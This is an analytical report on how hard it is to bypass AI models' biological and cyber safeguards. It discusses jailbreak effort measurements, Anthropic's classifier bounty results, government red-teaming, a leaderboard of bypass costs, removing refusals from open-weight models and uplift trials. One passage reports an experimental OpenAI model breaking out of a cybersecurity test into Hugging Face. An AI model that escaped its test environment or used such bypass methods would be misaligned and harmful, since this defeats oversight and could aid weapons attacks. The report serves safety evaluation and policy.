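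Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears, though he has rarely seen it raised, is that the people who could use such help may not want it. Most people who commit mass violence alone are disturbed and may lack the patience for months of careful work. A biological attack could also infect the attacker, and it is hard to aim at chosen victims. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. He still calls a lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because some terrorists are patient and one success could kill millions. Hundreds of people have asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but we can't tell from their questions how far toward an attack they would go.

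### Matching the response to the severity

Hayum accepts that bypasses are inevitable, because no set of training examples teaches a model perfectly which requests to refuse. He therefore wants governments to judge each bypass by how broadly it works, what it unlocks and how many people can obtain it, and then choose a response, from a simple fix to withdrawing the model.

Anthropic made a similar case when the US government restricted Fable 5 over a cybersecurity bypass, arguing that recalling models for narrow bypasses as a standard practice would stop nearly every new release. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, but the reasoning holds if no model can resist every bypass. It is difficult, however, to decide who should judge severity. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, while officials stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Hayum wrote that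 its severity remained contested.

A critic of the safeguards could accept Hayum's proposal too, and simply expect more bypasses to score high.

### The points in dispute

The two views depend on several questions of fact:

- **Effort and detection.** How long does a skilled person need to bypass the best-protected models, and how often does the developer notice first? Timed tests of finished products, with account monitoring switched on, would answer this.
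- **Alternatives.** Can an attacker who fails with those models get equally good help from a less protected one? Testers could put the same questions to both and have specialists grade the answers without knowing their source.
- **Practical help.** Does the information make an attack more likely to succeed than books and search engines would? Controlled trials with laboratory work, using trained biologists as well as novices, would be better evidence than opinions about transcripts.
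- **The number of answers needed.** If one or two are enough for a trained person, narrow bypasses are much more serious than developers assume. The same trials could record where participants got stuck and what got them moving again.
- **Motive.** How many people want to carry out such an attack and would persist for months? No experiment can measure this, so the best evidence is likely to come from police investigations and developers' records of misuse.
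- **The cost of caution.** How much legitimate research do the safeguards block or delay? Even a small danger can justify strict safeguards if they cost science little, and developers could measure that cost by having biologists review a sample of blocked requests.

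## How much effort it takes to bypass the best-protected models

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute said its experts needed over seven hours to find a universal bypass of one leading model's biological safeguards. A month later, Anthropic announced that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its newest classifiers without finding one. These figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that safeguards improved enormously in a few weeks or that either organisation was wrong. The Institute reported how long one successful search took, while Anthropic added up the time of everyone who tried. The testers also differed in skill, and the two organisations meant different things by "universal".

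### Refusal rates

Many tests report only the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tests models with harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best performers refuse over 90% of the latter.

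The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI. SecureBio says the best performers combine safeguards in the model with safeguards around it, and OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's biological filters for SecureBio's capability tests. If the filters were also off for this test, the 66% reflects only the model's training. Refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts are also a poor measure of effort, because a model could refuse every prompt in the set and still answer the first person who tried a known bypass.

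The score also depends on who chose the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, includes results from tests that OpenAI built around cases its earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. Shortly before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its standard bypass test with a harder one based on red-teaming. After such a change, a new model can score worse than an older one did on the previous test and still be harder to bypass.

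Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful defence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared detectors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, by replaying about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With one detector at its best settings, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. But the researchers counted an attempt as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, even if the model had already produced part of a harmful answer, and they acknowledge that this may understate the success rate. Replaying old attempts also doesn't show how people would adapt to a new defence.

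### What the hours cover

Hours of expert work are a better guide to the effort an attacker needs, provided that readers know which work was timed. Finding a new bypass can take weeks, while copying a published one may take minutes. Anthropic scores the two separately in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity. A bypass gets the top score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. Most published tests time only the search, so they show how much effort the first attacker needs, but much less about the effort needed by anyone who copies the bypass before the developer fixes the weakness.

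The Institute's testers are specialists, and they sometimes get a lot of help. CyberScoop reported that when they tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with no protections, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. An attacker would have none of this and would probably need much longer to find the same weakness.

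Other differences favour the attacker, who can wait for somebody else to publish a bypass, whereas testers usually have a deadline. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more, partly because a biological attacker needs expertise both in the subject and in getting models to misbehave. Anthropic's scale distinguishes the two, and many people who have one lack the other. A bypass specialist may not notice that an answer about virology is wrong, and a virologist may give up after a few refusals.

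### Whether the answers are accurate

The better tests also grade the model's answers, because a bypass that produces nonsense is useless. Anthropic's testers sent hundreds of thousands of requests, which produced far too many answers for experts to read, so AI systems graded them. One system wrote a rubric of what a good answer to each question should contain, and another checked the answers against it.

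*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier paper on the method, includes the grader's instructions. Under these instructions, the grader looks for the topics in the rubric, relevant keywords in the right context, technical depth and concrete steps, but doesn't check whether the steps would work. An answer with serious errors could therefore pass if it met these criteria. A single correct sentence would fail for covering too little, even if it were all that a trained biologist was missing.

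AI graders are common in this field, but it is still unclear how reliable they are. The UK AI Security Institute uses them to score models' advice on laboratory problems, and says that checking the graders remains a significant part of its work on methods.

Anthropic also measured accuracy more directly by giving Claude Opus 4 a standard set of graduate-level science questions, first without a bypass and then with each of two bypasses. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with the first bypass and to 32% with the second. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The second bypass therefore made the model nearly useless for difficult science, though it kept a good part of its ability under the first.

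An attacker who knew both bypasses would pick the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect people to develop bypasses that reduce accuracy even less, and the UK Institute's testers may already have done so. The Institute reports that its universal bypasses reliably produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The loss of accuracy is therefore weak protection. It may hinder someone who uses the first bypass that works, but a skilled person can keep looking for a better one.

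### The UK Institute's fortyfold increase

The Institute has found a universal bypass in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its best-known result compares biological misuse tests on two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an existing public bypass to the first model. No public bypass was enough for the second, and developing a new one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two bypasses worked about equally well.

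The Institute credits the improvement to the extra layers of protection that several companies had added, including better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to faster fixes for the weaknesses that testers found. That explanation is believable, and the second model was clearly harder to bypass. But the comparison covers only two models, which the Institute does not name, and one test of each. The size of the increase is also sensitive to the first result, since ten minutes is roughly how long it takes to try a bypass that is already public. If the first developer had blocked that bypass, the expert would have needed to find another, and the increase might have been fivefold or twofold. The figure doesn't establish a rate of progress that will continue.

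Seven hours is also only one working day. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar bypass. That is probably right, but nobody has published a timed test with novices to show how much longer.

Progress has also been uneven. Basic, widely available bypasses still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to bypass. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and the Institute often found bypasses much more easily on other subjects. Even within a single subject, models answered some malicious requests without any bypass, so a model can have such gaps even when a universal bypass takes a long time to find.

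More capable models are not reliably harder to bypass. The Institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they had resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so this may not hold for biology. The Institute concludes that the amount of work a developer puts into its defences matters most.

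These results also go out of date quickly, partly because the Institute passes its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The seven-hour bypass has probably stopped working, and we can't infer from that figure how long the next one took.

### Anthropic's 1,700 hours

Anthropic tested four versions of its classifiers by offering outsiders rewards for bypassing them. The testers had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many rubric points as an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called a bypass high-risk if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

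| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that worked on all eight questions | Hours to find a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average, for those that worked on all eight |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100, for the one that worked on all eight |
| Second redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average, for the high-risk ones |
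| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30, for the high-risk one |

As the last row shows, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, about what one full-time employee works in a year, and found a single high-risk bypass. Whoever found it needed 30 hours. Either figure can accurately be cited as the time it took to bypass Anthropic's classifiers, but the 30 hours leave out everyone who failed, and the 1,736 hours include many people working separately, who probably repeated one another's failed attempts.

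The high-risk bypass was arguably universal under the paper's own definition. Anthropic says that nobody found a universal bypass of the final version, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But a footnote in the paper defines a universal bypass as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field, and the high-risk bypass worked on at least six of the eight. Anthropic expects attackers with narrow bypasses to get stuck, but one who could get detailed answers to six of the eight questions would not be stuck in that way.

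The numbers are also too small to show that the final version is much stronger than the others. Suppose it were no better than the previous generation and bypasses turned up at a steady rate per attempt. Testers making 198,000 attempts would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding no bypass that worked on all eight questions, and about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk bypass. The results suggest an improvement, but luck could account for a good part of it. Testers also sent well over a hundred requests an hour on average, so many attempts were probably small variations on one idea, which makes the evidence weaker than the totals suggest.

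The rows are also hard to compare for other reasons. Anthropic changed the questions and the reward scheme partway through. It used testers' own reports of their hours for the previous generation, but estimated the total for the final version from request timestamps, which may miss time spent thinking. The paper calls the 30 hours the longest "minimum" discovery time of any version. That is partly because there was only one bypass to time, and the fastest of thirteen searches will usually be quicker than a single search.

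According to another footnote, participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts on the second redesign, almost three times as many as on the final version, and none found a bypass that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal bypasses of that same version, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the best reason for caution about the final version, because the second redesign would look just as secure if the experts had not tried. Cunningham and colleagues thank testers from the British and American governments and the research group FAR.AI for their work on various versions, but don't report what each group found.

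The evidence still supports Anthropic's claim that its classifiers make bypasses laborious. A high-risk bypass of any of these versions took a typical successful tester a day or more of concentrated work, and most participants never found one. The final version refused only 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic, so it did not get its results by blocking many harmless requests. However, the evidence does not support the stronger claim that experts cannot find a universal bypass.

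### GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and later models

The UK Institute's six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5, which Ben Hayum cites in his commentary on bypass incidents, concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including longer tasks in which the model uses software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the testers could not check whether the final set worked because the version they received had a configuration problem. The public record contains no independent confirmation that the updates fixed the vulnerability.

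OpenAI had expert red-teamers test GPT-5.5's biological safeguards in separate campaigns. With sustained effort, the red-teamers got past the model's own training. OpenAI says that a classifier caught the most serious of these bypasses, and that the safeguards in place at launch blocked every verified high-severity bypass from the campaigns.

This is evidence that the second layer worked, and it is consistent with the case for stacking safeguards. The statement about launch is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer that already knows about a bypass should be able to block it. It would be more useful to know how long a new team needs to find a bypass that OpenAI hasn't seen, but for biology OpenAI describes the effort only as "sustained".

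Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 also covers the robustness of cybersecurity safeguards in more detail than that of chemical and biological ones. Its cybersecurity chapter describes robustness tests by the UK Institute, a reward programme and tests by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic concludes from this evidence that its cybersecurity safeguards are "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The sections on chemical and biological risks cover the model's capabilities and have no equivalent part on robustness. The conclusion about cybersecurity therefore may not apply to biology, even though both sets of safeguards use classifiers.

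For biology, the January results are the nearest substitute. Fable 5 has Anthropic's standard classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, plus broader ones that react to biology and chemistry as topics. The broader classifiers should make it harder to bypass than the system Anthropic tested in January, at least at its strict launch settings.

However, developers can adjust how strict their safeguards are, and the effort needed to bypass them presumably changes as well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, says the company chose strict settings so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Two months later, Anthropic loosened the biology classifiers to reduce false positives. A test from June would therefore have measured stricter safeguards than the ones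 biologists were using in September. The change doesn't necessarily make dangerous answers easier to get, because Anthropic was trying to unblock only harmless material, but a new test would be needed to check.

Developers have said less about how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards on their newest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from human red-teamers and also refuses fewer harmless ones. This comparison doesn't show how long it would take to bypass either model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits "strong" cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the company's ability to offer Fable 5.2 to all users. A decision of that size should rest on a measurement of how strong the safeguards are, and the announcement is no substitute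 for one.

### When machines do the searching

Hours of human work may soon be a poor measure of the effort needed to bypass these models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human testers and also ran an automated search for universal bypasses that took more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, equivalent to running about 80 chips continuously for a year. Anthropic's automated system has done well compared with human red-teamers, so these searches do more than repeat human work at lower cost.

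A developer that searches on this scale can fix many weaknesses before an attacker finds them. An outsider is at a disadvantage because they would have to pay for each attempt and send it through the company's monitoring. But an attacker could also automate part of the work with a capable model from elsewhere, and would then need less skill than the figures for human experts imply. The 700,000 hours measure how much searching OpenAI did, and can't be converted into the time or money an attacker would need.

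### The GAO's covert tests

Almost all of the results so far come from testers whom a developer had invited or rewarded. By contrast, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok covertly in spring 2026. Its investigators obtained feasible attack plans from all four, in less than 12 hours each, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO released that November.

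None of the plans involved chemical or biological weapons. Two platforms gave information about explosives and the other two about attacks on the power grid. Developers have put much more work into safeguards on biology, and the UK Institute found that safeguards on other subjects are often much easier to bypass. This suggests that the same investigators would have needed longer for a biological plan, and they might have failed. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its 12-hour limit covers producing a whole plan, whereas the Institute's seven hours cover the search for a bypass, so the two figures are close by coincidence.

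The tests are more informative about how finished products respond to a persistent user. Platforms refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these measures with bypasses that GAO describes as common. Laboratory tests of a classifier can't show this because they usually leave out what happens to the account. Defenders of the safeguards put a lot of weight on catching people between their first attempt and their first success. In these cases, the companies noticed a problem but still didn't stop the investigators.

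Biology could still be different, because a company may watch biological requests more closely and respond to a suspicious one with more than a suspension. GAO's results are a reason to test that assumption, but they are not direct evidence for or against it. GAO also says that the information was not new, and that the platforms added speed by turning it into workable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Its investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, a more demanding test than having an AI grade them against a rubric.

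### What would settle the question

Developers and government testers could resolve part of the disagreement by publishing more about the tests they already run. For each test of biological safeguards, they could report what the testers knew beforehand, which layers of protection were running, and how many hours all participants spent in total, including those who failed. These details would not help anyone repeat a bypass.

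Measuring how skill affects the effort required would take a new experiment. Researchers could give the same finished product to bypass specialists, to biologists with no experience of bypassing models, and to pairs with one of each. All would use ordinary accounts that the company's monitoring staff did not know about, and biologists who had not taken part would grade the answers. If the biologists working alone made no progress in a month and the specialists succeeded in a day, the safeguards would protect against most people who have the knowledge to use an answer, but not against a group that could recruit a specialist.

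Repeating the test after each repair, with a new team each time, would also help. If the first team takes seven hours, the second thirty and the third two hundred, developers are running out of weaknesses that people can find with reasonable effort. If every new team takes about a day, each repair still leaves another bypass that is about as easy to find, and a company would have to rely on noticing the attacker within that day.

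## Whether the least protected model sets the risk

An attacker who can't bypass Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can try another developer's. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It expects that someone refused by one model will try several more until they give up, attract attention or find one that complies. If so, public safety depends mostly on the least protected of the capable models available, and strengthening the safeguards on the best-protected model changes little.

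The model that matters is the easiest to bypass among those capable enough for the attacker's purpose. Almost any model can explain a textbook, but fewer can help with expert troubleshooting, and those may all be well guarded. Whether the least protected model sets the risk therefore depends on how much safeguards differ between models of similar ability, and on how much less capable the poorly protected models are than the rest.

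People do switch models when one refuses. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall's Scientific American article, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Hugging Face had a good reason to ask, but an attacker could switch models just as easily.

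Many people don't look for the least protected model, though. The hundreds who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons chose the best-known chatbot, and so did the physician arrested in India. Strong safeguards on popular products probably stop some people like this, even when a less protected model is easy to find.

### Four models under the same tests

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it would cost to bypass their safeguards. FAR.AI tested four companies' models with the same automated toolkit, sending several hundred thousand prompts about cyberattacks, explosives and CBRN weapons. It called a bypass universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),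 gives this estimate for the two strongest models.

| Model | Universal bypasses found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | None | Probably over $14,200, if the toolkit could find one at all |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Probably over $14,200, if the toolkit could find one at all |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Many (hundreds, counting Grok's) | Under $300 |
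| xAI's Grok 4.5 | Many (hundreds, counting Gemini's) | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

FAR.AI describes the spread as more than a hundredfold. That is true for Grok, since $14,200 is about 245 times $58. For Gemini, the published figures show only that the factor is at least about 47. The dollar amounts measure how hard it is to find a bypass with this toolkit, not market prices.

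The ranking has some outside support. The security company F5 (2026) runs its own ranking, which in August also placed Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines the attacks that any leading model should withstand. The standard includes only defences that some developers already use in their products, so a model that fails it is open to attacks that a competitor already stops. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure, and a model that passes may still be open to other attacks.

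Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a class of attack with a known defence. This suggests that Google and xAI could close most of the gap by spending more on safeguards, without waiting for a scientific advance. FAR.AI proposes that governments require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would give developers a commercial reason to meet it.

Attackers can learn from such a ranking which model to try, but they could have found that out themselves for less than $300. Without the ranking, customers and regulators couldn't easily have compared the four models.

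### What "none found" means

The leaderboard's main limit is that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who doesn't adjust each attempt based on what has worked. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. It reports that expertise multiplied the number of universal bypasses about tenfold for some models. That multiplier gives no estimate of how many an expert would find in the two models where FAR.AI found none.

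Other tests suggest that an attacker's ability to adapt matters even against strong models. Cisco's testers had more success with Claude Opus 4.5 when they could adapt to its replies, and expert red-teamers found universal bypasses of a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had withstood attacks in the company's reward programme.

Even for attacks of the kind FAR.AI tried, failing to find one that works doesn't mean that none exists. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, and all of them fail. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, but can't conclude that it is zero. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts, which software could easily make.

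More testing lowers the limit in proportion, so 10,000 failed attempts would bring it down to about 0.03%. But there can be far fewer attempts than prompts, because a tester has to try each candidate bypass on many requests to learn whether it is universal. If each candidate took 50 prompts, 100,000 prompts would test only 2,000 candidates, and the limit would be about 0.15%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. FAR.AI's toolkit builds its attacks from shared parts, so a model that resists one attack will probably resist many similar ones, and thousands of failures may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones. The $14,200 estimate presumably has the same weakness. When no attack succeeds, testing can support only a minimum cost, which depends partly on how much testing was done, and the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million.

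A model can also resist universal bypasses but still answer some dangerous questions that a user asks directly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in SecureBio's test. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups used different prompts and may have tested different sets of safeguards.

### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

Google and xAI run their own models, so they can add a filter or close an account at any time. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once it publishes the weights. Input and output classifiers, identity checks and monitoring all run outside the model, and a person who downloads it can leave them out. The trained refusals come with the download, but retraining on harmful examples can disable them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The developer can publish a better version later but can't repair or recall the copies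 people already have.

Tests of two Chinese models show that trained refusal may offer little protection on its own. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but complied 98–100% of the time after bypasses that took little skill. It also kept nearly all its ability in biology and chemistry after the bypasses. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot AI's newest model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% after a bypass.

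FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's model through the company's own online service, where DeepSeek could have added a classifier, so the model's poor result can't be blamed on its open weights. Being open and being badly protected are separate problems, and Grok 4.5 is badly protected even though its weights aren't open. But fixing DeepSeek's online service wouldn't make the downloaded copies any safer. The Minimal Standard has the same limit, because many of the defences that leading developers use run outside the model and don't come with a downloaded copy.

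Open weights also have benefits. The UK's AI Security Institute mentions private hosting, adapting models to particular tasks, and safety research. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that restricting American developers probably wouldn't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. Open-weight models are now widely used, too. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

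### What developers can do before release

Since a developer can't take back an open-weight model, most of the protection has to come before release. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that developers have tried filtering the training data, erasing knowledge from the finished model, and altering the model so that retraining recovers less of what they removed. All three methods aim to make the dangerous ability absent or hard to restore, so that safety depends less on the model refusing to use it.

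Developers can also test the worst case. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained them much as an attacker might, and reported that they still didn't reach its high-risk level. For an open-weight model, this is a better test than counting refusals because it assumes that attackers will remove the refusals. NBC News' bypass, which worked on 97% of attempts, is less worrying if the model couldn't give much dangerous help anyway, but that judgement depends on how well OpenAI brought out the model's full ability. A determined attacker can keep working on the model's files for years, with better methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

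Moonshot tried filtering for cybersecurity before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive abilities because of fears about AI-powered hacking. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data, and that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test, against 90.5% for a version without such measures. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the overall limit of cyber capability.

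The filtering had a measurable but modest effect, and the model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's figures don't show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by retraining the model on the missing material. They also concern hacking, so they provide little evidence about biology.

A developer can also keep certain abilities out of its public models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents in biology, supports doing this for the most dual-use abilities and offering them to vetted researchers instead. This form of trusted access works only while the developer of every comparable model does the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it is an open question how well any technical protection for open-weight models works in practice.

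### Whether weaker models are also less capable

It is hard to argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't capable enough to be dangerous, though that can be a fair defense for other models with weak safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every human expert who took SecureBio's test of 322 questions on practical virology, which are mostly about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. GPT-5.5 was the second.

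*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of refusals of biology requests, reports that Google nevertheless places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN risks, while OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google's own tests may have found limits that the virology test missed, or the two companies may set different thresholds. A high exam score doesn't prove that a model would help with a weapon, but it makes it harder for Google to argue that Gemini needs less protection because it knows less virology.

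The reply is stronger for open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by a margin that several groups have estimated. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability and tracks cybersecurity separately in its *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated the lag in offensive cybersecurity.

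| Source | Date | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, estimated a lag of about a year. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind, but CAISI added unpublished tests and put the lag at eight months. Developers may have trained their models on public test questions, deliberately or not, so CAISI's figure is probably the safer guide for this model. The gap doesn't seem to be closing quickly, at least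 for hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Institute found that a model with weights published in November performed about as well as one that Anthropic had released in June, and concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same.

None of these estimates measures help with biological or chemical weapons, and an average across fields can hide a much smaller gap in science. On one of CAISI's cybersecurity tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On a test of research-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek scored 74%, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72%. CAISI didn't keep that test private, so DeepSeek's score may somewhat overstate its ability.

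An earlier comparison that directly concerned biological risk found an even smaller gap. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The result doesn't support the idea that open-weight models are especially weak in biology, though it comes from one test more than a year ago, and closed models have improved a lot since.

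A lag also protects the public only until the weaker models become good enough to be dangerous. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI had applied its high-risk biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent. If models of that generation needed those safeguards, people can now download one of similar general ability and run it without them. If OpenAI was being overcautious, the same problem will arise a few months after closed models do become capable enough to need the safeguards.

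The least protected model probably sets the risk for abilities that open-weight models already have, at least from attackers willing to look for one. For abilities that only the newest closed models have, those models' safeguards still matter a great deal, and the increasing effort needed to bypass them delays attackers, probably by months rather than years. Governments could use that time to strengthen other barriers, such as the screening of DNA orders.

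### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology and chemistry. CAISI or the AI Security Institute could produce one by using unpublished questions to compare each major open-weight model, with its refusals removed, to closed models with their filters off. They could publish the lag without publishing the questions. The weakest models would matter much less than FAR.AI suggests if the lag were two years, but if open-weight models caught up within two months, even perfect safeguards on the best models would do little to stop an attacker willing to wait.

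When police investigate someone who asked a chatbot for help with a weapon, they could record whether that person tried other models, in what order, and whether a refusal ended the search. A few dozen such cases would show how many people look for a less protected model. If most stopped at the first refusal, protecting the most popular products would prevent more harm than it would if the least protected model set the risk.

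## Whether the information obtained makes an attack more likely to succeed

Bypassing a model's strong safeguards, or finding a model with weak ones, helps an attacker only if the answers get them further than a search engine would have. Experts can read a transcript and say whether it alarms them, but measuring that gain, called uplift, takes an experiment.

### How an uplift trial works

The design of these trials comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task, and have graders judge the results without knowing who used the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be more motivated or skilled than those who don't. In a large enough trial, these differences roughly even out, so any remaining gap between the groups' results is probably due to the model.

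A model would look very helpful if the comparison group had no sources at all, so these trials usually let that group use the ordinary internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Its comparison group could use search engines, textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots, messaging apps and the AI summaries that appear above search results.

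This comparison isolates what AI adds, though fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI. It doesn't measure what bypassing safeguards adds, which would require comparing a finished product with the same model stripped of its safeguards. None of the trials described here did that.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose safe tasks that require similar skills. Participants in the laboratory trial worked towards producing a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Other trials are done on paper, with exam questions, written laboratory instructions or plans that specialists grade. These tasks can be easier than an attacker's work, for instance because researchers supply the equipment, or harder, because participants face a deadline or cannot get help from other people. A trial therefore shows the difference between the two groups more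 reliably than it shows anyone's actual chance of making a weapon.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They had eight weeks of four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher or written instructions. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of what novices could have got from those models after bypassing the classifiers.

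The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, so its apparently negative result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size assuming that about 19% of the internet group and about 40% of the group with models would finish. The results are compatible with models cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

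Partial progress is more informative. In the cell task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that gap was statistically significant. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

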